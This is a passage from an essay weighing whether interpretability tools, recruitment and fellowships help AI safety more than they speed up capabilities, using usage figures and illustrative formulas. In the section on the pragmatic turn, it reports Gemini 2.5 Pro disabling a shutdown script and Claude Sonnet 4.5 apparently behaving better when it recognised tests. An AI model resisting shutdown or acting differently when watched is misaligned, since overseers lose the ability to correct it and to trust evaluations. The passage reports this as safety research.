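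Ready-made sparse autoencoders save the most computing. They describe a layer's activations with a few features, or concepts, from a large dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides autoencoders for several models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one eight-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders replace the 4,096 numbers at each layer with 50 or 100 active features from a dictionary of about 64,000.

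*Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to build a collection of sparse autoencoders for ten of its own models. A beginner can load one of these autoencoders with a few lines of code using SAELens, a library for training and using them. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team said it had given basic research on the method a lower priority but hoped the collection would still be useful to others.

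Some interpretability work requires no programming. Neuronpedia, a website created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, lets visitors search 50 million features, see which texts activate each one, and strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's answer changes. It also offers circuit tracing, which draws a partial graph of the internal steps leading to an answer. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the library behind these graphs with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, and Anthropic released it. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire recorded a two-part video course, "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", for people who don't know how to read the graphs.

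### How many people use them

The developers and a few outside sites publish figures that measure different things. The download counts below come from DepScope's *transformer_lens* and *sae-lens* pages. NDIF lists the papers that used it, and Neuronpedia counted the graphs. The NNsight figure is the number of stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects, shown on a copy of NDIF's GitHub page.

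| Tool | Published figure |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 19,775 downloads a week (April 2026) |
| SAELens | 18,241 downloads a week (May 2026) |
| NNsight | 891 stars (April 2026) |
| NDIF | 32 papers |
| Neuronpedia | almost 5,000 circuit graphs made by users (mid-2025) |

Adding the first two rows would count some installations twice, because SAELens needs TransformerLens to run and normally installs it automatically. Most of the TransformerLens downloads could come from people who wanted SAELens. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, since one researcher may install a library on a new rented machine every day, and automated tests may install it many more times.

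Growth is easier to establish. SAELens had 2,577 downloads a month about two months after its first release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page. The 2026 figure is about 30 times as high. NNsight had 155 stars eight months after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight* page, and now has nearly six times as many. Automated installation could explain some of the increase in SAELens downloads, but probably not the increase in NNsight stars.

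### From user to applicant

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, wrote that starting interpretability research now often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", because AI models can do so much of the programming. They described several projects by people outside the large labs. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, took a method that systems biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks and applied it to Neuronpedia's circuit graphs. Olah had hoped for this kind of borrowing in 2019. Zach Goldfine was still learning the subject through ARENA, a training course popular with people entering AI safety, when he built software that can run on a MacBook and repeats published experiments on other models. He used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on six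 open models.

Developers also look for users in other fields. *NDIF*, a 2026 presentation, invited computational neuroscientists to use the service to explore parallels between artificial and biological networks. NDIF partners with a group of 63 universities and colleges to find and support users, many of whom could not otherwise work on a very large model.

People like Kenney and Goldfine now have public code that employers can read. Because applicants are already plentiful, the tools help most if they let people practise long enough to meet employers' standards. But AI assistance also makes applicants harder to judge. If a model can produce a respectable project for a few dollars, that project is weaker evidence that the applicant could do the next one.

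Capabilities teams can hire from the same pool, but how much they want someone may depend on which tools that person learned with. Someone who has spread a large model over dozens of chips to study it has a skill that pretraining teams want. NDIF handles that engineering for its users, so they may learn as much about how models work but become less useful to a team that trains models.

### The same code in an audit and a product

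*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists goals for the field including monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, controlling their behaviour, predicting what they will do, and improving how they are trained and run. Work on any of these can start with recording a model's activations and changing some of them.

Auditors have begun to build on the shared tools, though on a small scale. One package based on TransformerLens combines circuit analysis with checks for compliance with the European Union's AI Act. It had 820 downloads in a month (PyPI Stats, *glassbox-mech-interp*). In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) described an experimental dashboard for probing a model's safety. Lin also expected the code to help with applied projects "both safety-related and not", and encouraged startups to adapt it.

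The Qwen Team described in detail how a developer can use such tools on its own products. One of its models sometimes switched to Chinese when answering a question in English. The team ranked the features active in a bad answer, found one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. It then penalised features for the wrong language during training. To fix endless repetition, the team amplified the features associated with repetition to induce the problem deliberately. This produced bad examples that are otherwise rare, which reinforcement learning could then teach the model to avoid.

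The team also used the same autoencoders to classify toxic text in several languages and write new safety training data. So one release improved both the product and its safety, and a startup like Goodfire sells both. The product improvements were modest, since a model that stops mixing languages is more pleasant to use but not much closer to being dangerous. The team trained its own autoencoders, partly with techniques from published papers, so it could have done this work even if outside software had been kept private.

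### 1a3orn's case for open tools

In the 2023 argument over publication, a participant writing as 1a3orn thought that people underestimated the harm of secrecy because they imagined interpretability as a theory that one great insight would complete. A small group could keep such an insight to itself without losing much. 1a3orn expected the field to depend at least as much on software, which gets better because people use it. Cars and guns improved through many small changes, and PyTorch improved because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation or rewrote parts of it. A library restricted to trusted colleagues would get far less of this help.

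1a3orn conceded that open tools would probably speed up capabilities research, but still favored them. 1a3orn would prefer a world in five years where capabilities were six months further along and developers routinely looked inside their models to one where capabilities were delayed by six months and developers lacked the tools. 1a3orn also acknowledged that this view of the field might be wrong, and that insights and software must both matter to some extent.

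The tools' later history mostly supports the claim about use. Users kept requesting support for particular models in TransformerLens, and its previous maintainer did much of the design for a new version that makes models easier to add. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, extended Anthropic's circuit tracing to cover attention, and a Meta researcher helped add support for another type of component. Neuronpedia credited the developers of three tools with the update that let it trace circuits in Google's Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 corrected some flaws that researchers had found in the original Gemma Scope.

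Most of these changes made the tools easier to use or extended them to more models, but did much less to show whether the explanations are true. Thousands of users can notice when a library crashes, but finding out that a plausible feature label is wrong takes a careful experiment. Open development also depends on fewer people than the comparison with PyTorch suggests. DepScope lists a single maintainer for SAELens, and Larson took over TransformerLens in February 2026 because its previous maintainer needed to step back.

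### What six months would cost

1a3orn did not explain why open tools would be worth six months, but we can roughly estimate how useful they would have to be. Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in 5.5 years without open tools and in 5 years with them, and that the aim is to finish as much safety research as possible before then. If the number of researchers stays the same, the tools have to make safety research 10% more productive to break even, since 5 × 1.1 = 5.5. If the field grows by 25% a year, as Kidd estimated, the tools have to make it about 18% more productive, because the lost six months would have come when the field was largest.

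That figure is an average over all safety research, much of which doesn't use interpretability. If interpretability researchers are a fifth of the total and only they benefit, they would have to become almost 90% more productive. Good software might achieve that, compared with having none, but it's a lot to require. The calculation leaves out the benefit 1a3orn cared about most, that ordinary developers would examine their own models. It also leaves out what governments and everyone else could have done with the extra six months.

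The larger doubt is whether open tools speed up capabilities research by anything like six months. The critics' worry about the much larger capabilities workforce applies to tools as well as findings. Suppose there are 600 safety researchers, which is McAleese's estimate for 2025, and 30,000 capabilities researchers. Suppose also that 200 safety researchers and 600 capabilities researchers use a tool, and that each user gets 10% more done. All of these numbers except McAleese's are invented. Capabilities research then gains three times as many hours of work as safety research. But safety research as a whole speeds up by 3.3% and capabilities research by 0.2%, which over five years is less than four days. A bigger workforce is therefore not enough to justify the worry. Either a large share of capabilities researchers must use the tools, or the few who do must make discoveries that help the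 rest.

One participant in the 2023 discussion expected discoveries of that kind eventually. On this view, a tool's value for safety is roughly proportional to its value for capabilities. Existing tools explained so little that they neither did harm nor helped safety much, but a tool that let someone read a network's algorithm and rewrite it by hand would greatly help both safety and capabilities. If so, the small improvements in *Qwen-Scope* are weak evidence about what better tools will do, and the case for releasing today's tools doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

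Withholding free autoencoders would mainly hurt students, academics and outside auditors, because Google DeepMind and Alibaba can afford to train their own. Small AI companies would also lose out, since they, like universities, can't afford 110 petabytes of storage.

### The usage data nobody seems to have

Measuring which side gains more would require knowing who uses the tools, what for, and what they would have done without them. Download records don't include this information. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide to the records kept by Python's main software library, lists details such as the project, version, installer and Python version. None of these distinguishes a doctoral student from a product team. Some releases don't even have a download count, including Hugging Face's copy of Jacobian Lens, a recent Anthropic tool.

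Papers are more informative because they name their authors and describe the work. NDIF automatically searches for papers that cite or use its tools, and asks researchers to email when they publish. But a company that uses NNsight to fix a chatbot has little reason to write a paper about it, so counting papers will make the tools' users look more academic, and probably more concerned with safety, than they are.

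A survey of users could provide better evidence. In April 2026 Larson promised one for TransformerLens, mainly to collect feedback on the software, but no results seem to be public. It could ask people where they work, what they last used the library for, and how they would have done that work without it. If most users working on capabilities said they would have built the same thing in-house within a week, open tools would be speeding up that work very little, but if many said they would never have tried, the critics would have a stronger case. The survey could also ask whether the library was a person's first contact with AI safety, then follow up a few years later to find out where they went. Product teams may be the least willing to answer, so the share of users who decline would be almost as important as the replies.

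## Whether interpretability takes people from other safety research

If a survey found that half of TransformerLens's users now did safety research, some of them would probably have tested models for dangerous behaviour or worked on AI control without interpretability. Each of these people adds only the difference between what they achieve in interpretability and what they would have achieved in that other work.

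Suppose a year of interpretability research contributes as much to safety as *r* years of other safety research. Suppose also that a share *d* of interpretability recruits would otherwise have done that other research, and that the rest would have done no safety research. Each year a recruit spends in interpretability then adds the equivalent of *r* − *d* years of other safety research, on average. If *r* is 0.8 and half of the recruits would have done other safety research, the average gain is 0.3 years. If nine-tenths of them would have, there is an average loss of 0.1 years. If *r* is above 1, the net effect is positive even if every recruit would have done other safety research. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation again leaves out anyone who takes the job a recruit would have had.

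### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used interpretability when teaching AI safety courses because students found it so engaging, but by 2023 regretted steering too many people into it. Segerie called interpretability a honeypot, meaning that it was very good at attracting technical people, most of whom could do more good in other safety research.

Segerie cited some figures to support this. At the ARENA training course, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, drew about three times as many participants to its interpretability events as to those on other technical subjects. The interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get, and Segerie worried that rejected applicants were becoming discouraged.

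These figures measure what interests beginners and are weaker evidence about their careers. Someone who had run the ARENA course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and didn't have to be about safety. Students had chosen interpretability partly because they had spent a lot of time around people who worked on it. By the end, some thought better of interpretability and some thought worse, but their opinion of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently. The competition figure is also ambiguous, because an event that attracts three times as many people may be taking them from other events or bringing in people who wouldn't have attended one otherwise.

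Segerie also thought *r* was low. For almost any safety goal, Segerie expected some other method to work better than interpretability. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had caught one of its models deceiving people, it would probably have caught it through ordinary prompting. Segerie preferred work such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, attempts to make models misbehave, and technical research to support regulation.

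Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. Ngo thought it was a mistake to demand a detailed account of how basic research would be useful, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. Ngo saw interpretability as the most promising route to a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thought that was reason enough to do it. Segerie replied that this argument could justify almost any research. Ngo did accept that, based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers, people were "probably overweighting" interpretability.

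Their positions are partly compatible, because Ngo was defending the research as a whole, while Segerie's figures were about the next people to join. A field can be well worth having even if its 500th researcher adds less to it than a 50th researcher would add to a smaller field.

Ngo suspected that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative that looked as promising. Ngo thought the best remedy was for somebody to explain clearly why other research was worth doing, and that Segerie had mostly listed alternatives without arguing for them. In the same discussion, Segerie admitted to a broader concern that technical alignment research got too much money and AI governance too little. If governance is the alternative that matters, interpretability may displace less work than Segerie's figures suggest. Segerie came to interpretability looking for a way to use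 a background in mathematics and machine learning, and many people like that would never have considered policy work.

### Moon rockets

In 2024 another critic suggested that interpretability was popular partly because commercial incentives had helped to steer researchers who wanted to save the world into it. The critic thought that their work could help AI companies find inefficiencies in their models, and that the companies benefited from idealism much as the United States had during the space race. At the height of the race, the country spent 4.4% of its federal budget on it. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, but scientists could work on the moon programme with more enthusiasm than they would have felt for missiles.

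The history is open to question. One reader pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. The more important objection came from a researcher who replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise, so its commercial value could hardly explain its popularity. This researcher thought people chose interpretability because they could find well-defined projects and learn quickly whether an idea worked, whereas most of the research that might align much more powerful systems offered neither and was miserable to do. The same researcher often argued that more people should do that research anyway.

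Others proposed a third explanation, that interpretability teaches skills any machine learning employer will pay for. Young researchers can therefore try it at little risk to their careers, and labs know how to judge their work. The critic who had drawn the analogy agreed that interpretability's accessibility was a large part of the explanation, and was open to being persuaded that it was the main part.

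These explanations imply different values of *d*. If companies are diverting idealists who had already decided to work on safety, most of those people would have done other safety research, so displacement is high. If people come because the projects are manageable, many would otherwise have found only vague problems and given up on safety research, so displacement is lower.

Figures from MATS fit the second explanation slightly better. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability. By January 2026, Kidd put interpretability's share of the programme at 26%. Its commercial value had grown in the meantime, as investment in Goodfire shows, so if the rocket analogy held, its share should have risen. The fall makes sense if other kinds of safety research had also begun to offer manageable projects. But a presentation can feature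 interpretability without being mainly about it, and MATS chooses its mentors, so the fall may have little to do with what applicants wanted.

### Passing through

In a July 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that lots of people now in mechanistic interpretability "otherwise wouldn’t be doing safety work", and that Nanda might be one of them. Nanda also thought that a bias towards one field puts people in the wrong places. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view: the field was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, but it still needed people because AI safety as a whole had too few and some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else in safety.

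Nanda attributed part of the imbalance to other fields' poor marketing. AI control, for instance, could be presented as a battle of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer, but its researchers had seldom made it sound so exciting. Interpretability also had better tutorials. If this is right, other fields could lose fewer people to interpretability by copying what it does well, without anyone having to discourage students from pursuing it.

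People who enter safety research through interpretability can later move to another part of the field. Suppose the hypothetical physicist's lab had moved her after two years to a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics, interpretability led to five years of safety research, although counting by subject would attribute only two of those years to it. If she would otherwise have tested models for all five years, interpretability took her away from that work for two years, but what she learned may have made her better at it in the other three.

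Nobody seems to have published data on how often people leave other safety research for interpretability. In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS reported on employers, publications and funding, but not on whether people had changed research area. When alumni said how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These would help someone change research area, but they don't show that anyone did.

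People and organisations have moved both into and out of interpretability. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked on interpretability, had partly moved on to other things by 2023. Jesse Hoogland joined MATS to work on deceptive AI but became interested there in how models develop during training, which Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, now studies. Hoogland's move looks like displacement, although safety research will have gained from it if Timaeus proves as promising as Kidd hopes.

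### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but it changed direction at the end of 2025. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would now concentrate on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measure its progress on related tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A long-standing sceptic of interpretability, who said that most people "pivot quietly", thanked Nanda for being open about the change.

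Nanda's main example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, apparently because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with recognising tests, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the pattern might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but Nanda's team thought this unlikely. This simple method also worked better than sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024.

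In another case, the team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Researchers elsewhere had reported that models sometimes resisted being shut down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script when it was given a list of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. Nanda's colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the project.

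Interpretability researchers did this safety research, but it wasn't interpretability, because the explanation came from the model's words and instructions rather than its internal workings. The team accepted that its new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability and cared little about the label. Its members had moved into other safety research without changing jobs, so neither a staff list nor an alumni survey would show the move. This is good evidence that experienced interpretability researchers can work on other safety problems, but weaker evidence that a beginner whose only skill is training sparse autoencoders could do the same.

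It also gives some support to both sides of the 2023 argument. Segerie would have predicted the shutdown case, since the simplest method without interpretability was enough. In the Sonnet case, Nanda's team couldn't think of any other method it expected to work better. When a researcher would otherwise have done other safety work, the time spent on methods that disappointed is part of what that work loses. The team concluded that its work on sparse autoencoders had gone much more slowly than necessary because it had not tested them on practical tasks early enough. Segerie, meanwhile, had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

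### Objections to the change

Ngo had been sceptical of Segerie's reasoning and was also sceptical of the reasoning behind the pivot. Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by asking what would have most impact within ten years, and feared that much of the safety field had stopped trying to solve alignment. Ngo later said that Nanda's team was not the main target and was more principled than other work Ngo had in mind. Another researcher replied that some people sincerely expect modest improvements to reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress in the world comes from such improvements.

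If Ngo is right, basic interpretability research is worth more than practical tests show, and moving people out of it could be a loss. Nanda's team thought some of the field should keep doing basic research. But it expected curiosity to attract more than enough people to that work, so it wanted the next researcher to be more pragmatic.

In 2026 another critic argued that the pragmatic approach was a trap. Researchers who study a model's internals do extra work, and on practical tasks they have to compete with simpler methods. They may also stop trying to understand the model, because only an improved score counts as progress. The critic's example was a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledged that the describing model could report things that the activations did not contain, so the method might fail both as an explanation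 and as a safety tool. The critic wanted researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a measurable result.

This would mean that a recruit who does pragmatic interpretability adds less than one who stays in basic science or changes subject. The objection is strongest when researchers insist on using model internals after a simpler method has worked. Nanda's team tries to avoid this by starting with the simplest method, as it did in the shutdown case. It also allows projects that aim at understanding, provided the explanation leads to a prediction that could be wrong. But a correct prediction about a model's inner workings may impress a manager less than a lower rate of deception, so the critic's worry about what researchers will choose to work on is reasonable.

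### Second choices

Fellowship applications could provide a better estimate of *d*. In the last stage of applying to MATS, people apply to one or more streams, each run by a mentor or a small group of mentors, and rank them. The mentors then rank the applicants they want. The figures below, for summer 2026, come from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. They leave out Nanda's stream, which has its own selection process.

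| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Share ranked by at least one stream in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 6.8% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 8.6% |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 9.4% |

Interpretability was still the hardest of the three to get into, as it had been in Segerie's time, but it no longer attracted the most applicants. Only 1,059 people applied in total, so at least 244 people, or 40% of the interpretability applicants, must have applied to both interpretability streams and streams that test for dangerous capabilities. According to MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, 840 of all applicants applied to three or more streams. Many interpretability applicants were evidently willing to do other safety research.

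Interpretability applicants who are willing to do other safety research would still need a mentor in that area to want them. Mathematical ability was the best predictor of whether interpretability mentors would rank an applicant, but it made little difference in the other two areas. This analysis is based on only a few dozen successful applicants, but it suggests that some of the mathematicians interpretability attracts would not have got a place elsewhere. That would make displacement lower than the overlap in applications implies.

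MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 21 their second. MATS did not break these figures down by research area, but it has the applicants' ranked lists, so it could check what those who put an interpretability stream first put second. A second choice in AI control would suggest that interpretability may have drawn the person away from other safety research, while a second interpretability stream would suggest a stronger attachment to the subject. The lists alone would not settle the question, because some applicants choose a stream more for its mentor than its topic.

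A better comparison would follow MATS applicants who put interpretability first, both those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed. If 60% of those who missed were doing other safety research two years later, *d* would be roughly 0.6 for such applicants. If most had left for finance or a doctorate in topology, *d* would be much lower. MATS would need several cohorts to get a useful sample, because few applicants are that close to the cutoff.

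Even then, the result would apply only to people who had already decided to seek a safety fellowship, who are probably more likely than other recruits to have done safety research anyway. It would miss academics who took up interpretability after reading a paper and never applied to MATS. The organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop could reach some of these academics by asking authors at submission what they would have worked on instead of interpretability.

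## Adding people and institutions to a net estimate

Better data on what recruits would otherwise have done would solve only part of a funder's problem. Some recruits stay in safety research, others leave for capabilities research, and all would have done something else without interpretability. The formula below combines these possibilities for one additional recruit. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any published estimate.

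V = *a*S − *w*A − (*l* − *q*)C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Net value of drawing one more person into interpretability |
| *a* | Chance that the recruit stays in safety research |
| *w* | Chance that they would have done other safety research anyway |
| *l* | Chance that they move to capabilities research |
| *q* | Chance that they would have done capabilities research anyway |
| S | Good done by a safety career that began in interpretability |
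| A | Good done by a career in other safety research |
| C | Harm done by a career in capabilities research |

S, A and C are on the same scale, so C = 2S means that one capabilities career does twice as much harm as one safety career does good. The chance *w* is the same as *d* in the displacement formula, and *q* is the same as *p* in the formula for academics.

Leakage does harm only where *l*, the share of recruits who move to capabilities research, exceeds *q*, the share who would have gone into it anyway. Suppose 5 of every 100 recruits move to capabilities research, but 10 would have gone into it if they had never heard of interpretability. Recruiting them has then reduced the number of people in capabilities research by five. An alumni survey would find the five who moved but couldn't identify the ten, so it would make a helpful programme look slightly harmful.

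### How much harm a leaver would have to do

Clay's LinkedIn data, despite its weaknesses, suggests setting *a* at 0.80 and *l* at 0.045. If none of the recruits would otherwise have worked on either safety or capabilities, *w* and *q* are both zero, and V is 0.8S − 0.045C. This is positive unless the harm done by one person who leaves for capabilities research (C) is more than about 18 times the good done by one person who stays (S).

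If half of the recruits would otherwise have done other safety research that was just as valuable (*w* = 0.5 and A = S), the threshold falls to about 7. It falls because recruiting has added fewer people to safety research to offset the same harm from the leavers.

| Assumptions (with *q* = 0) | V turns negative if C is more than |
|---|---|
| 80% stay, 4.5% leave, no displacement | 18 times S |
| 80% stay, 10% leave, no displacement | 8 times S |
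| 80% stay, 4.5% leave, half displaced | 7 times S |
| 80% stay, 10% leave, half displaced | 3 times S |
| 5% leave each year for ten years, no displacement | 3.6 times S |
| 5% leave each year for ten years, half displaced | 1.3 times S |

The 10% comes from MATS's ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in capabilities. The last two rows assume that everyone starts in safety research and never leaves AI. If 5% of those still in safety research move to capabilities each year, the group spends about 22% of its time over the decade on capabilities research. Short-term surveys can't rule this out, so the comfortable threshold of 18 depends heavily on what people do after the surveys end.

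Setting *q* to zero makes recruiting look worse than it probably is, and setting *w* to zero makes it look better. The two errors won't cancel for every group. Machine learning students probably have a high *q*, people who already worry about AI risk have a high *w*, and physicists may have low values of both.

### What one safety researcher is worth

The thresholds are useful only with some idea of how C compares with S. In 2023 MATS judged that an additional median MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional median capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things with little bearing on advanced AI, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy problems left than capabilities research did. If leavers were median capabilities researchers, C would be between a tenth and a fifth of S, and every row of the table would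 give a positive answer by a wide margin.

The person who later gave the eight-to-one ratio for MATS had become more optimistic. They thought one median safety researcher probably offset closer to 100 median capabilities researchers, though they did not consider 10 unreasonable. Neither estimate came with a calculation, but a simple model shows how such numbers could arise.

Suppose there are *K* capabilities researchers and *s* safety researchers, and that doubling *K* would halve the time until AI becomes dangerous. If the aim is to finish as much safety research as possible before then, the quantity to maximize is *s*/*K*. Adding one safety researcher raises this by a fraction 1/*s*, and adding one capabilities researcher lowers it by a fraction of about 1/*K*. One safety researcher therefore offsets about *K*/*s* capabilities researchers, which is 10 if capabilities researchers outnumber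 safety researchers ten to one and 100 if the ratio is a hundred to one.

MATS's two figures could therefore differ mainly because they count different people as capabilities researchers. Counting everyone who publishes on machine learning gives a large K and a high exchange rate, but most of those people barely affect the arrival of dangerous AI. Counting only people at frontier labs lowers both numbers, and that group more closely resembles the alumni who leave for those labs.

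### A better ratio and less time

Someone defending MATS in an online discussion argued that even very high leakage into capabilities research would be acceptable, because the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would still improve. In their example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, which lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered it very pessimistic to assume that half of the fellows would go into capabilities research.

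The ratio improves in this example, but capabilities research also speeds up. If progress depends on the number of researchers, dangerous AI that was ten years away is now about nine and a half years away. The safety field will complete about 14,300 years of work before then instead of 10,000. Someone who cares only about the amount of safety research should welcome the change. But governments have almost six months less to pass laws, and extra safety researchers can't make up for that or do much to shorten an experiment that has to run for several years.

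The example also assumes that all researchers are equally productive. If each of the 500 who go into capabilities research does as much as ten of the people already there, they add the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is still seven to one, but dangerous AI arrives in six years and eight months, more than three years sooner than it would have without the programme. In that time the larger safety field completes only 10,000 years of work, the same amount as it would have without the programme.

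The result is much better if 800 recruits go into safety and 100 average ones go into capabilities, which matches MATS's ratio of eight to one. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls to 5.6, and dangerous AI arrives only about five weeks sooner. These numbers support the defence of MATS, provided the 800 would not have done safety research anyway.

### Leavers who are far above the median

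MATS's own reasoning suggests the median researcher is a poor guide to the harm leavers do. If most capabilities researchers contribute little, a minority must account for most of the progress. Suppose a tenth of the researchers account for 90% of it. Then they each contribute, on average, 81 times as much as a researcher in the other 90%, which is the group that includes the median researcher.

The two alumni who reported working on pretraining at Anthropic probably belong in that top tenth. For people like them, MATS's rate of five to ten median researchers would put C between 8 and 16 times S. That is below the threshold of 18 for a programme without displacement, but above the threshold of 7 for one where half the recruits are displaced. With 10% leakage, V would be negative with or without that displacement. At the later rate of 100 median researchers, C would be about 0.8 times S, and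 V would be positive in every row of the table. These results depend on an invented figure for how unequal researchers are, but they show that an exchange rate for median researchers isn't enough to determine whether V is positive or negative.

Leavers may do less harm than this, because a frontier lab can usually hire someone else. If the next candidate for the pretraining job would have done 90% as much, the leaver adds only the remaining tenth, and C falls to between 0.8 and 1.6 times S. The same discount applies to safety jobs, but it may be smaller there, since Kidd said that safety employers struggle to find people who meet their standards. Junior researchers may be easier to find. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025.

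The commenter who gave the ratio example also thought it might help to have capabilities researchers who know about AI safety. Such researchers might respond sooner to new evidence of danger and move back to safety research. They might also misuse what they had learned, but the commenter guessed that the benefits would be larger. This is plausible for someone who left safety research reluctantly, but less so for someone who never took the arguments about risk seriously.

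A fellowship could also do harm when *l* is lower than *q*. The formula uses the same C for both, as if people would have had the same capabilities job either way. But a student who would otherwise have spent a career on image generation might meet a mentor from a frontier lab and end up working on pretraining there. If leavers do 81 times as much harm as the median, one such person outweighs 80 others whom the programme kept out of median jobs. MATS argues that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. That supports a high *q*, but it does not show that they would have reached the most consequential teams.

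Founders are the extreme case. In the same discussion, one participant argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of earlier efforts to build the safety field, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who attributes the labs to field-building should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent an AI catastrophe. One of them expected much less acceleration in future, because so much money and talent already goes into AI. That seems right for an ordinary recruit in 2026. But a single founder could still do more good or harm than the rest of a cohort, so an average based on a few hundred alumni may miss most of the effect.

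### What the people who stay do to capabilities

The formula so far treats S as if safety research did no harm. Kidd's claim that all safety work is capabilities work suggests subtracting something from S, and even a small amount matters because many more people stay than leave. Suppose each person who stays advances capabilities a tenth as much as each person who leaves. With 80% staying and 4.5% leaving, the leavers contribute 0.045C per recruit and the stayers 0.08C, so most of the harm comes from people whom every survey counts as successes.

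One participant in the ratio discussion made a stronger version of this argument. Methods that make today's models reliable may not work on systems much smarter than people. If so, these methods mainly help companies sell AI and build the next model sooner, and their developers count on the capabilities side of the ratio. The participant no longer held the most extreme form of this view, that almost all current alignment work backfires.

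Whether this argument applies to a recruit depends on their project. It would apply more easily to Goodfire's work on making a model invent fewer facts than to research on detecting when a model recognises a test. A funder who accepts even half of the argument would want to know what alumni work on, because the share employed at safety organisations is weak evidence of whether the net effect is positive or negative.

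### Counting each recruit once

The field's standing and shared tools also draw people into interpretability, so adding up the recruits apparently due to each effect can count the same person several times. Neel Nanda, for example, has described a long series of influences, including a novel-length piece of fan fiction, a summer camp, a student group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of safety internships. Nanda nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but later worked at Anthropic with Olah as mentor and found that mechanistic interpretability was a great fit. After that, staying in AI safety was more or less settled.

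Several of these influences may have been necessary. If each programme counts Nanda as a recruit who would not have joined without its work, all of them could be right, but a funder who adds up their claims will count the same person several times. Interpretability came late in the series, so it mostly raised *a*, the chance of staying.

Double counting also affects the field's statistics. In 2023 a large funder of AI safety training asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, but the same person could name both. About 21.5% of the alumni in Clay's dataset had done another fellowship, so adding up the fellowships' placement figures would overstate the number of people placed.

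To avoid double counting, a funder can estimate the total number of recruits once and multiply it by V. The funder then credits tools separately only for making people who would have been in the field anyway more productive. Standing gets separate credit for money, access and policy, and a separate debit for false reassurance. If an AI Forge grant pays for a new doctoral student, the funder should count the student as a recruit and not count the grant again as a benefit. If the grant instead frees a lecturer from teaching for a term, the extra research time belongs under standing.

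The shared tool in the earlier example raises productivity by the equivalent of 20 more safety researchers and 60 more capabilities researchers, so it does more good than harm only if C is less than a third of S. For recruits, the threshold was between 1.3 and 18 times S. Recruits look safer because most of them stay in safety research, whereas three-quarters of the tool's hypothetical users work on capabilities. At MATS's exchange rate for median researchers, the tool would still be worth releasing, but not if its capabilities users were mostly on pretraining teams.

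An estimate can also count the same result twice, once as a paper and again as part of its author's work. The hypothetical physicist's workshop paper is part of what she did in her two years in interpretability. If a direct count already credits the paper, S should include only her other contributions.

### Setting recruits against an H3

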